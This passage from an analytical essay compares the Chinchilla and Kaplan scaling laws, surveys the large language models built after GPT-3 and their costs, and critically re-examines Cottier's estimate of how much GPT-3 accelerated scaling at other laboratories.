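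The team trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, the longest sixteen times the shortest. It then used the training curves to find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The model sizes in those runs show how the best size grows with the compute budget.

The team chose nine amounts of compute and trained models of many sizes with each. Larger models got fewer tokens, so every run in a group used the same amount of compute. Plotted against model size, the losses in each group form a valley. Models on the left are too small to learn much more, and models on the right are too large to train on enough text. The bottom of the valley is the best size for that amount of compute.

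**A fitted formula.** The team fitted an equation of the same form as Rosenfeld's to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that never goes away. Combining the equation with the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the best size and the best amount of data for any budget:

N ∝ C^(β / (α + β))  and  D ∝ C^(α / (α + β))

If the loss falls equally fast with size and with data, α equals β and both exponents are one half.

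| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three methods suggest that a laboratory should increase size and data about equally. With ten times the compute, it should make the model 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan's rule makes the model 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times as large and the text only 1.9 times as long. The gap widens quickly:

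| Increase in compute | Parameters (Kaplan) | Data (Kaplan) | Parameters and data (Chinchilla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Suppose a laboratory has a well-balanced model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, and then gets a thousand times the compute. Under Kaplan's rule, it would train a model with 155 billion parameters on 130 billion tokens, while under DeepMind's it would train one with 32 billion parameters on 640 billion tokens.

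### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann's team estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test this prediction, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times the data. The prediction was a long extrapolation, since the largest of the nine fixed budgets had been less than a hundredth of Gopher's.

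| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension for high schools) | Not comparable | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 varied tasks) | No score | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 29.9% | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA, without examples | 76.2% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag, without examples | 78.9% | 79.2% | 80.8% |

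Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lost on four. Its average was also above the 63.4% that the forecasters had expected for June 2023. Because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it needs about a quarter of the arithmetic for each token it generates.

The comparison is imperfect because the team also changed how the parameters were updated, how text was split into tokens, and the mixture of sources, and some of these changes help by themselves. A model trained on four times as much text is also more likely to have been trained on some of the test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two large runs to compare and none at intermediate scales. But a smaller model beat a much larger one by a wide margin with the same amount of training compute, when Kaplan's rule had implied that it should lose.

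Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. It makes training text much more important. By DeepMind's estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what GPT-3 got, and a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion. At 1.4 tokens per word, 21 trillion tokens is about 15 trillion words, close to the 14 trillion that Hassabis thinks the internet holds.

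The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

### Why the two laws differed

Hoffmann's team gave two reasons for disagreeing with Kaplan's. The more technical one concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually start with large steps and gradually shrink them, and the loss is lowest if the steps become small just as training ends. Kaplan's group used one schedule for all its models and recorded losses along the way. A model partway through the schedule is still taking large steps, so its loss is higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there.

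This makes short runs look worse than they are, and the error is greatest for the smallest budgets. A reader would conclude that a small budget is best used on a small model with a long run. With a large budget, the runs reach the end of the schedule and the error disappears. The best model size therefore appears to rise more steeply with compute than it really does.

The other reason is that Kaplan's models were smaller. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. DeepMind found that the best model size grows a little more slowly at large compute budgets, so extrapolating from small models overestimates it. If this slowdown continues, even Chinchilla's rule leads to models that are slightly too big.

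The way the two groups counted parameters probably contributed too. Kaplan's group left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and DeepMind counted them. The choice matters mainly in small models. In the smallest Gopher model, the table of these parameters has 512 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens, or about 16 million of the model's 44 million parameters. In Gopher itself, the table makes up 0.2% of the total. Leaving it out makes small models seem to grow faster than they do. From the 44-million-parameter model to the next one up, with 117 million, the size grows 2.7 times with the table counted and 3.3 times without it.

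Hoffmann and colleagues did not work out how much of the gap each cause explains. They also reported an implausibly narrow range for the parameter exponent in their fitted formula, 0.454 to 0.455. A few hundred training runs could hardly pin down an exponent to a thousandth, and the range doesn't overlap with the one from the fixed-budget method, 0.462 to 0.534, which is about seventy times as wide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructs part of the data and challenges these intervals. The mistake matters for anyone planning a model with the formula, which gives 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, while the training curves give 67 billion. It doesn't support Kaplan's rule, since the other two methods give nearly equal growth in parameters and data without using the formula.

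### Whether Kaplan's advice produced oversized models

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the oversized models of 2020 to 2022 on both Kaplan's paper and the example of GPT-3. Comparing the model sizes that Kaplan's rule and DeepMind's rule would have recommended can separate these two kinds of influence. The table applies Kaplan's formula for the best model size to the compute of four large models. For DeepMind's rule, it starts from 67 billion parameters at Gopher's compute and scales that number with the square root of compute.

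| Model | Parameters | Best size by Kaplan's formula | Best size by DeepMind's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 500 billion | 50 billion |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 800 billion | 67 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 1.1 trillion | 80 billion |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.4 trillion | 140 billion |

All four models are several times larger than DeepMind's rule recommends, but much smaller than Kaplan's formula recommends. They are still too small by Kaplan's formula if large batches waste half of the compute, which would cut the figures in the Kaplan column by about 40%. So nobody, including OpenAI, followed Kaplan's formula.

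The other laboratories seem to have copied GPT-3's amount of text. Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens, and so did Jurassic-1, AI21's counterpart to GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG used 270 billion, although it had 2.7 times GPT-3's compute and would have used about 390 billion under Kaplan's rule. DeepMind left more than two trillion tokens unused, so a shortage of text doesn't explain its choice. The simplest explanation is that its researchers took a recipe that had worked and made the model bigger.

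Kaplan's paper still mattered because it made that recipe look reasonable. Google had trained T5 and Meena on far more text for their size. By DeepMind's rule, the best size for T5's compute was about 18 billion parameters, so T5 was already close with 11 billion. The rule may not fit T5 exactly, because its design is somewhat different. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and should have had nearly 30 billion, so it was further from its best size than GPT-3, which was three and a half times too large.

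The originators' advice thus moved the field from one side of the best ratio to the other. This did limited harm. Laboratories got worse models than they could have had for the same money, and the models were so large that they were expensive to run. But laboratories also learned how to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and a big round parameter count drew attention that a trillion extra tokens would not have.

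### Whether DeepMind would have found the laws alone

DeepMind clearly had the ability. Its experiments covered a wider range than OpenAI's in the direction that mattered, used larger models, and led to a better rule. Irving, the person who linked the two laboratories, is not among the 22 authors, so this work did not depend on him. Rosenfeld's formula had also been public since September 2019 for anyone who wanted to apply it to larger Transformers.

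DeepMind might have asked this question later without OpenAI's work. Hoffmann's team began with the practical problem that a laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once and has to choose the size in advance. This problem arises only when a laboratory plans to spend millions on a single language model. DeepMind faced it because of Gopher, whose scale was at least partly due to GPT-3. Hoffmann's team also presented their paper as a correction to the work of Kaplan's group. They used that group's rule for counting compute, compared every result with theirs, and credited them with showing that loss depends predictably on size over many orders of magnitude. Rae's team gave Kaplan's group less credit for being first, writing in the Gopher paper that such power laws had been found independently by Kaplan's group and in an earlier study of recurrent networks.

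So Chinchilla is better evidence of how long the scaling laws would have been delayed than of how long the spending on large models would have been. If any laboratory had built a model on the scale of Gopher without knowing OpenAI's curves, its managers would soon have wanted to know whether they had chosen the right size. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published its answer to that question, Chinchilla, fifteen months later. It therefore seems fair to guess that without Kaplan's paper, the scaling laws would have appeared one to two years after the first giant model, or possibly sooner, since a team starting from nothing would not have had to overturn a published result.

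That last point counts slightly against the originators. From January 2020 to March 2022, laboratories had a precise-looking answer to how large a model should be, and it came from the group with the best model. That answer gave DeepMind no obvious reason to vary the amount of text when it planned the Gopher family. Without it, somebody might have tested size and data together from the beginning, as Rosenfeld had, and the first large models might have been smaller and better.

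## When organisations began to spend on scale

Google and DeepMind were already building larger networks when GPT-3 came out, so it is hard to tell how much of their later spending GPT-3 caused. Other organisations make a better test because most had never built anything near this size, and their papers explain why they now did.

### The models that followed

In the case studies summarised by Rethink Priorities, Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models from the year or so beginning in May 2021. None seemed to be a deliberate copy of GPT-3. The table lists the main ones from outside Google and DeepMind, plus Meta's OPT-175B, which was a deliberate copy. Compute is estimated with the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

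| Public from | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver, a South Korean internet company | 82 billion | 300 billion | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
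| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, a Chinese server maker | 245 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | Not counted | Not counted |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |

HyperCLOVA only just reaches the 10²³ FLOP threshold in Cottier's definition. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, ran their main tests on a version trained on only 150 billion tokens, which would fall short. The announced model was also larger than any in the paper. In August 2021 VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* listed HyperCLOVA as larger than Jurassic-1, but the largest version in Naver's paper a month later was less than half Jurassic-1's size. ERNIE 3.0 Titan may not meet the definition because it is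 not a pure next-token predictor. Baidu trained it on several tasks at once, such as filling in hidden phrases and putting sentences back in order.

Two other projects came close. Huawei's PanGu-α, from April 2021, had up to 207 billion parameters and ran on 2,048 of the company's own chips. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *PanGu-α* that their models were still under-trained. The largest had 16 times as many parameters as the next largest, but its training loss was only about 3.5% lower. Kaplan's formula for model size would predict a drop of almost a fifth, given enough text. The team compared only the two smaller models on its main set of language tasks, and Naver's researchers described the largest as ongoing work.

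EleutherAI's volunteers had plenty of text but too few chips. They trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 GPUs, against the 992 that Meta used for OPT-175B, and the training took about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Their text collection, the Pile, was more influential than their model, and it helped richer organisations build the kind of model EleutherAI could not afford. AI21 privately confirmed to them that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all used parts of it.

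### The reasons the developers gave

AI21's paper, *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges OpenAI's influence most openly, stating that GPT-3 inspired the company's models. AI21 used OpenAI's published training settings and partly imitated its mixture of text. It also trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, but its tokens were longer and so covered about 39% more English text.

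Meta's team also began with GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to roughly match its size and performance so that outside researchers could study such a model directly. They largely kept OpenAI's design to reduce the risk of failure, but still had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of broken hardware. On average, OPT-175B did about as well as GPT-3 when the prompt contained no worked examples, and somewhat worse when it did.

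Microsoft and Nvidia were already enlarging their models before GPT-3, so their case is less clear. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, wrote that the gains from larger models had compelled them to continue the trend, and gave GPT-3 as their main example. The team included Rewon Child, who had moved from OpenAI to Nvidia, and three former Baidu researchers. The two companies would very likely have gone beyond 17 billion parameters anyway, though perhaps not to 530 billion in one step.

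Three of the papers also discuss the scaling laws. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) cites Kaplan's group for the finding that Transformers improve steadily with size, data and compute, and then calls GPT-3 a milestone. Naver's researchers checked the law on their own Korean models and found that it held. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest claim for the laws, that their discovery had led to an abundance of work on ever larger models. But Black and Biderman's group was describing other people's motives, and it was the only group discussed here without the money to act on the discovery at full scale.

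Baidu's explanation is the most surprising, because the company had measured its own scaling curves in 2017. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) begins by crediting GPT-3 with showing that larger language models had enormous potential. Several of the researchers behind the curves had left by then, so Baidu may have forgotten their results. Even so, it built a giant model only after GPT-3 appeared, four years after measuring the curves.

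None of these developers gave general intelligence as the reason for building its model. AI21 wanted to challenge OpenAI in selling language models as a service, according to VentureBeat. Naver pointed out that Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, which left room for a Korean version. Huawei gave a similar reason for building a Chinese one. AI21's team wrote that radical advances would need more than larger networks, longer training and extra data, before adding, "But size does matter." This comes close to rejecting the strong scaling hypothesis, although the paper describes a model slightly larger than GPT-3. These companies could want a model to compete with GPT-3 without sharing its builders' beliefs.

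### What the first wave cost

Cottier estimates that the chips for GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. He puts the total at $49 million, including failed attempts and smaller experiments. Two years later, Meta paid about $1.7 million for OPT-175B's final run and $6 million in all. Newer Nvidia chips account for much of the difference. At Meta's price per unit of compute, the final runs of the five models in the table whose compute is known would have cost a total of about $10 million.

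Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up his cases, ahead of sponsored computing time and free software. The copied settings support his ranking, since a company that had arrived at the idea alone would probably have made more of its own choices. Falling prices offer another explanation for the timing. Perhaps these companies built large models in 2021 and 2022 because they could finally afford them, and GPT-3 only happened to come first. Free software from Nvidia and Microsoft for splitting a model among many chips also made the job easier, and AI21, Naver and Meta all used some of it. But lower prices don't explain why the companies wanted large models.

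At these prices, a large company could match GPT-3 for less than the cost of an office building, so its executives did not have to stake the business on the result. Cottier was 85% confident that the only organisations publicly known to have built such models in the two years after GPT-3 were companies with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, or partnerships that included one. Universities and volunteers lacked these resources on their own, but many companies could have tried and did not.

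### Microsoft's two investments

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion before either of the 2020 papers appeared. The money helped to pay for the model that made the scaling laws famous. Cottier and colleagues credit the partnership with helping OpenAI rapidly increase its training compute.

In January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI, which newspapers put at $10 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were already in advanced talks, so ChatGPT's release did not start the negotiations. By then OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4, which Cottier and colleagues estimate took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than sixty times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI and Microsoft had therefore committed to a far larger model before ChatGPT existed, and well after the originators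 had left. The earlier models had evidently convinced them, and OpenAI's remaining staff could continue the work without the people who had designed GPT-3.

### What ChatGPT added to GPT-3

ChatGPT descends from GPT-3. OpenAI further trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series to hold a conversation. The method came from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had made better at following instructions.

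That training had three steps. First, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model on them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network was trained to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the model so that its answers scored well with the second network. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For this purpose, the extra training helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger. The scaling laws did not cover gains of this kind, because they measured only how well a model predicts text.

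The originators also contributed to this method. It builds on a technique for learning from people's comparisons of a system's behaviour, which had appeared in a 2017 paper whose authors included Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Amodei and Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped develop both the model beneath ChatGPT and the technique that made it pleasant to use. Other people at OpenAI combined the two and put the result on a free web page.

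ChatGPT's interface may have mattered as much as its training. In May 2022 Branwen predicted that the big companies would withhold their best models from the public for fear of embarrassment. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen called this the essay's most important wrong prediction. Branwen considered ChatGPT only a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient interface, and thought nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen its popularity. Branwen compared its release to the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, and suggested that GPT-4 or a later Anthropic model might have caused the same panic if ChatGPT had not.

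Google responded within months. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a rival chatbot that at first ran on a version of LaMDA, and in April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind. Branwen writes that Sundar Pichai ordered the merger and told the new group to concentrate on Gemini, a model meant to beat ChatGPT. By this account, the order ended work on Gato, DeepMind's attempt at one network that could play games, control robots and talk.

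Google already knew that larger models work better when ChatGPT was released. It had presented PaLM seven months earlier and had had a chatbot since Meena. Its executives learned from ChatGPT's release that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, and that a competitor might take their customers if they waited. That gave them a commercial reason to concentrate people and chips on one model, which Luan had found so difficult to do at Google.

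### When the big money arrived

The largest sums are in the annual accounts of the big technology companies, which report their spending on buildings and equipment. The table gives these amounts in billions of dollars.

| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft (year to June) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24 | 17 | 15 | 14 | 69 |
| 2020 | 22 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 93 |
| 2021 | 25 | 61 | 19 | 21 | 125 |
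| 2022 | 31 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 150 |
| 2023 | 32 | 53 | 27 | 28 | 140 |
| 2024 | 53 | 83 | 37 | 44 | 217 |

Spending rose sharply in 2020, the year of GPT-3, but nothing in the figures looks like a response to it. Amazon accounts for about four fifths of the increase between 2019 and 2021, and it was building warehouses for customers who were shopping from home during the pandemic. Alphabet spent slightly less in 2020 than in 2019. The figures couldn't show a response to GPT-3 anyway, because a training run costing a few million dollars is too small to be visible in rounded totals.

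Spending did not jump immediately after ChatGPT either. Excluding Amazon, the other three companies together spent about $87 billion in each of 2022 and 2023. Their total then rose by more than half the following year, to $134 billion. A delay of about a year is plausible, because a company has to order chips and put up buildings before most of the cost appears in its accounts, but a delay of four years after GPT-3 is much harder to explain. Some of the earlier growth may still have been for AI. In May 2022 Branwen wrote that Facebook and Google had already invested heavily in chips, and forecast that a $10 million training run would become an ordinary expense. That forecast was far too low, even though Branwen was one of the most committed believers in scaling.

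In November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Sutskever, Patel spoke of an investment in AI worth 1% of GDP. If he meant American GDP, that is about $300 billion a year. He also cited estimates that OpenAI alone spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on research experiments, more than a hundred times Cottier's figure for all the computing behind GPT-3.

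Much of this money does not go to training larger models. Sutskever pointed out that his competitors raised their biggest sums for inference, running finished models for users. A company with millions of chatbot users might build data centres to meet demand even if it expected its next model to be no larger than the last. So although capital spending is good evidence of when AI became a big business, it is a poor measure of how many executives believed in the scaling hypothesis.

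### 2020 or 2022

Sutskever told Patel that an age of research ran from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025. He credited the change to the scaling laws and GPT-3, after which "suddenly everyone realized we should scale". Companies loved the idea, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest. A manager who pays for more data and compute can expect a better model, whereas researchers may find nothing.

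Sutskever's account convincingly describes what companies could have known, but it oversimplifies what they did. Branwen could find no imitators in late October 2020, and most language researchers surveyed in 2022 still doubted that scaling would be enough. Sutskever probably used "everyone" to mean the people he worked with. He also has an interest in when the period ends, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, much less than its main competitors, and he would like investors to believe that ideas once again matter more than size. That interest doesn't affect his choice of starting date, which gives Kaplan and Amodei credit he could have claimed for himself.

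2020 is the better date for when spending on large training runs began. Apart from Microsoft and Nvidia, the companies in the first table had shown little sign of planning large models before GPT-3. Within two years they had built them, often using GPT-3's settings, and said the idea came from GPT-3. The scaling-laws paper explains less of this spending. It gave researchers a measurement to repeat and cite, but Baidu had already had similar curves for years without acting on them.

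Late 2022 is a much better starting date for the hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. ChatGPT brought in customers, which gave companies a reason to spend that did not depend on anybody's theory of intelligence. The originators contributed indirectly to this second wave. OpenAI built ChatGPT on their model, partly with a technique that two of them had helped to invent, but they had left by then. Google already had a chatbot that its staff enjoyed using. The surge in spending may therefore have depended more on who was first willing to release a very large model to the public than on who first trained one.

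## Estimates of how much sooner GPT-3 made others scale

The companies that built their own versions of GPT-3 might have trained large language models eventually anyway, so the question is how much sooner GPT-3 led them to do it. The most detailed estimate is Cottier's, made in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. His best guess was that GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, and he thought there was a 90% chance that the true figure was between one and 18 months.

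Cottier started by estimating, mainly from how fast training compute had been growing, that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. That figure compares GPT-3 with a forecast, while the six-month figure compares what Google and DeepMind did with what they would have done had they not known about GPT-3. Deriving the second from the first takes some judgement, because a model can arrive far ahead of forecasts without influencing anyone.

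### Eleven months ahead of the trend

Cottier estimated when experts in the spring of 2020 who had not heard of GPT-3 would have expected a model trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. He made three guesses and averaged them, using compute trends from an early version of *AI Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI.

Cottier made one guess by drawing lines through the compute of earlier models and extending each by eye, with a straight edge, until it reached GPT-3's compute. The date when a line reached that level depended heavily on which models and years he included, so he weighted five versions by how much he trusted them.

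| Models behind the line | Growth per year | Reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3 | Weight | Months contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | 6.3 times | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Language models, recent years | 12.6 times | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| All models, whole deep-learning era | Not given | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
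| Unusually large models only | 2 times | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| All models, recent years | 2.5 times | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 | 7.5 |

The contributions add up to 25 months. But most of these lines run through the middle of the data, and OpenAI was not trying to build an average model. Cottier thought experts would have expected GPT-3 sooner than this, and gave the guess a weight of only 0.3.

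He based another guess on the upper range of the data. Language models trained with about ten times the trend line's compute were common. Google's Meena, for instance, used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP when the line was at about 10²². So he calculated when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and got late July 2020, two months after GPT-3 came out. He considered this method less rigorous but closer to what he wanted to know, and gave it a weight of 0.5.

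The remaining guess came from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. This person told Cottier that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Other groups had been training larger and larger models every few months, the researcher said, but not everyone could see that scale was the main ingredient. Cottier counted the remark as 12 months, with a weight of 0.2. Altogether:

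0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

### How much depends on single choices

The 75-month line has a tenth of the weight in its group but supplies 7.5 of the 25 months. Cottier called its data very noisy, and it implies that nobody would have matched GPT-3's compute until October 2026. He left it out when he worked out how widely the lines disagreed, yet kept it in the average. Without it, the other four weights add up to 0.9, and the calculation becomes:

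(6.8 + 1.8 + 6.6 + 2.2) / 0.9 ≈ 19.3 months

0.3 × 19.3 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 9.2 months

So one doubtful line adds almost two months to the final figure. Other reasonable changes matter more.

| Change to Cottier's calculation | GPT-3 came early by |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| Drop the 75-month line | 9 months |
| Keep only the two lines for language models | 8 months |
| Drop the expert's remark | 11 months |
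| Drop the average trends altogether | 5 months |
| Weight the three guesses equally | 13 months |
| Assume a leading model is 3 times above the line instead of 10 | 15 months |

The guess with the most weight, in the last row, has little support. It uses the same trend line as the 17-month estimate but allows for ambitious developers to be ten times above it. Because the line rises 6.3 times a year, a factor of ten is worth 15 months, which cuts the estimate from 17 months to two. Cottier chose ten by looking at the chart. He set aside Google's 2016 neural translation system, which stood about 350 times above the line, as too extreme for experts to have planned by. With an allowance of 350 times, somebody should have reached GPT-3's compute in 2018, when Shazeer was calculating the price of a supercomputer.

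The interval of 5 to 17 months is also too narrow. The four lines that Cottier kept for this purpose have a standard deviation of 10 months, and he used 10 months on either side of each guess as a 90% interval. If errors are normally distributed, that covers only about 68% of cases, and covering 90% would take more than 16 months on either side. He then combined the guesses as if their errors were unrelated, which narrowed the range to six months on either side. He acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider because two of the guesses rest on the same data and trend. If those two are wrong together, and each guess gets a proper 90% interval, the range runs from GPT-3 making others scale about three months later to making them scale about two years sooner.

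GPT-3 was therefore probably early, but the trends alone can't rule out that it arrived about when it was due.

### From eleven months to six

Cottier treated the 11 months as a strong starting point for the speed-up at Google and DeepMind, then adjusted it by intuition. He had two reasons to lower it: Turc, the former Google engineer, had not found GPT-3 surprising, and the leading developers had become more interested in pretrained language models since the first GPT and BERT in 2018, which a trend line through older models would not fully capture. Both suggest that Google and DeepMind were closer to a model like GPT-3 than the trend implied. Cottier also widened the interval because he had "almost no knowledge" of what either laboratory was planning in 2020.

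Lowering the figure seems right, but nothing in the evidence favours Cottier's final figure of six months over three or nine. Only one of the three people he relied on gave a length of time, which was a year. He had already counted that remark towards the 11-month figure, so he used it twice, though he gave it little weight. Irving's testimony that GPT-3 gave DeepMind an organisational push supports a speed-up but doesn't indicate its length.

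Starting from a trend in compute has a more basic problem. According to Cottier's own case studies for Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind lacked insight into the value of scale. The trend in past training runs is a poor guide to when someone would have had that insight or persuaded the people in charge of the chips.

Cottier also estimated that, if OpenAI had not published its two papers, it would have taken six months (with the same interval) for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. For the model, this looks too short. DeepMind knew about GPT-3 and still did not finish training Gopher until December 2020, seven months after the paper, and Cottier found no faster rival. Without GPT-3's example, laboratories would probably not have been faster. If GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have been ready in about June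 2021, 13 months after GPT-3 came out. Cottier's speed-up therefore fits better with a gap of about a year before the next such model, unless another company would have built one sooner.

The shorter estimate could still be right if another developer had a similar model almost ready in May 2020 and held it back to avoid looking like an imitator. Cottier put the probability of this below 50%. He reasoned that such a developer would have improved the model and published it within another six months, and nobody did. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year after finishing it, which weakens that argument. But Cottier had no positive evidence of a hidden model either.

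He also asked whether a rival could have built a GPT-3 from the scaling-laws paper alone, which OpenAI posted on 23 January 2020. He thought it was just about possible in four months: two to prepare, one to train, and one to evaluate and publish. Meta's experience with OPT-175B suggests that this is too optimistic. Even with faster chips and GPT-3's recipe to work from, Meta took 78 days to get from the start of the project to a trained model, including 33 days of training, and then another four months to publish. At that speed, a company that started on 23 January would have published in August. So no rival had time to respond publicly to the scaling-laws paper before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and we cannot tell from the dates what effect the scaling-laws paper would have had by itself.

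### What the six months measure

Cottier estimated the effect of knowing that GPT-3 existed. His figure is easy to misuse as an estimate of how much depended on the originators' presence at OpenAI.

Suppose that without the originators, OpenAI would have built a similar model three months later. Google and DeepMind would then have got the same push three months late, and would have lost at most about half of the six months that GPT-3 saved them. They would have lost all six only if OpenAI had built nothing comparable in time to influence them. Six months is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best guess of how much the originators sped up Google and DeepMind through GPT-3.

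On the other hand, the figure covers only two laboratories, both of which had their own reasons to enlarge their language models. AI21, Naver and Baidu had shown much less sign of planning a giant model before they saw GPT-3, so it may have saved them more time. The figure also excludes any delay at OpenAI itself.

### A check with newer figures

Epoch AI has since revised and extended its data, which allows a simpler calculation than Cottier's. It isn't fully independent, since he used an earlier version of the same database, but it avoids lines through average models. We can start from a leading language model that came before GPT-3 and work out how long compute would have taken to reach GPT-3's level at a steady rate of growth:

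months needed = 12 × ln(GPT-3's compute / earlier model's compute) / ln(growth per year)

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of T5 (October 2019) at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, Meena (January 2020) at 1.1 × 10²³ and GPT-3 (May 2020) at 3.1 × 10²³. If training compute grew by a factor of 6.9 a year, the step from Meena to GPT-3 would take 6.4 months. The two papers were only four months apart, so GPT-3 came about two months ahead of that trend.

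The table repeats this for other rates. Two of them come from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 study that also calculated growth using only models released up to June 2020. Its "notable" models are those that were highly cited, set a record, had historical importance or gained many users.

| Assumed growth per year | Early by, starting from T5 | Early by, starting from Meena |
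|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (notable models of all kinds, 2010 to June 2020) | 16 months | 7 months |
| 5 times (leading language models since 2020) | 10 months | 4 months |
| 6.9 times (models among the ten largest at release, 2010 to June 2020) | 7 months | 2 months |

The estimate depends mostly on whether Meena is included. Meena used more compute than any other language model before GPT-3, but it was a small chatbot, so T5 better represents the general language models people were building. Measured from T5, GPT-3 came seven to 16 months early, and Cottier's estimate of 11 months is near the middle of that range. The column with the lower estimates is more plausible if Google could easily have used Meena's compute to train a larger model.

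The slow growth in training compute after GPT-3 also suggests that GPT-3 was early. In Epoch AI's data, the next published language model with more compute than GPT-3 is AI21's Jurassic-1, in August 2021, at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The record rose by a fifth over those 14 months, but would have risen about sevenfold if it had grown fivefold a year. Google published no language model with more compute than Meena until September 2021, 20 months after Meena. One would expect a jump followed by a long pause if OpenAI had trained a model ahead of its time and the others needed a year or more to catch up.

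The pause looks somewhat longer than it was because DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year. But GPT-3 was also finished before it was published. If Cottier's low-confidence guess is right and OpenAI finished training it in October 2019, the record less than doubled in the 14 months before Gopher was ready, which is still far slower than the long-run trend.

### Whether growth changed around 2020

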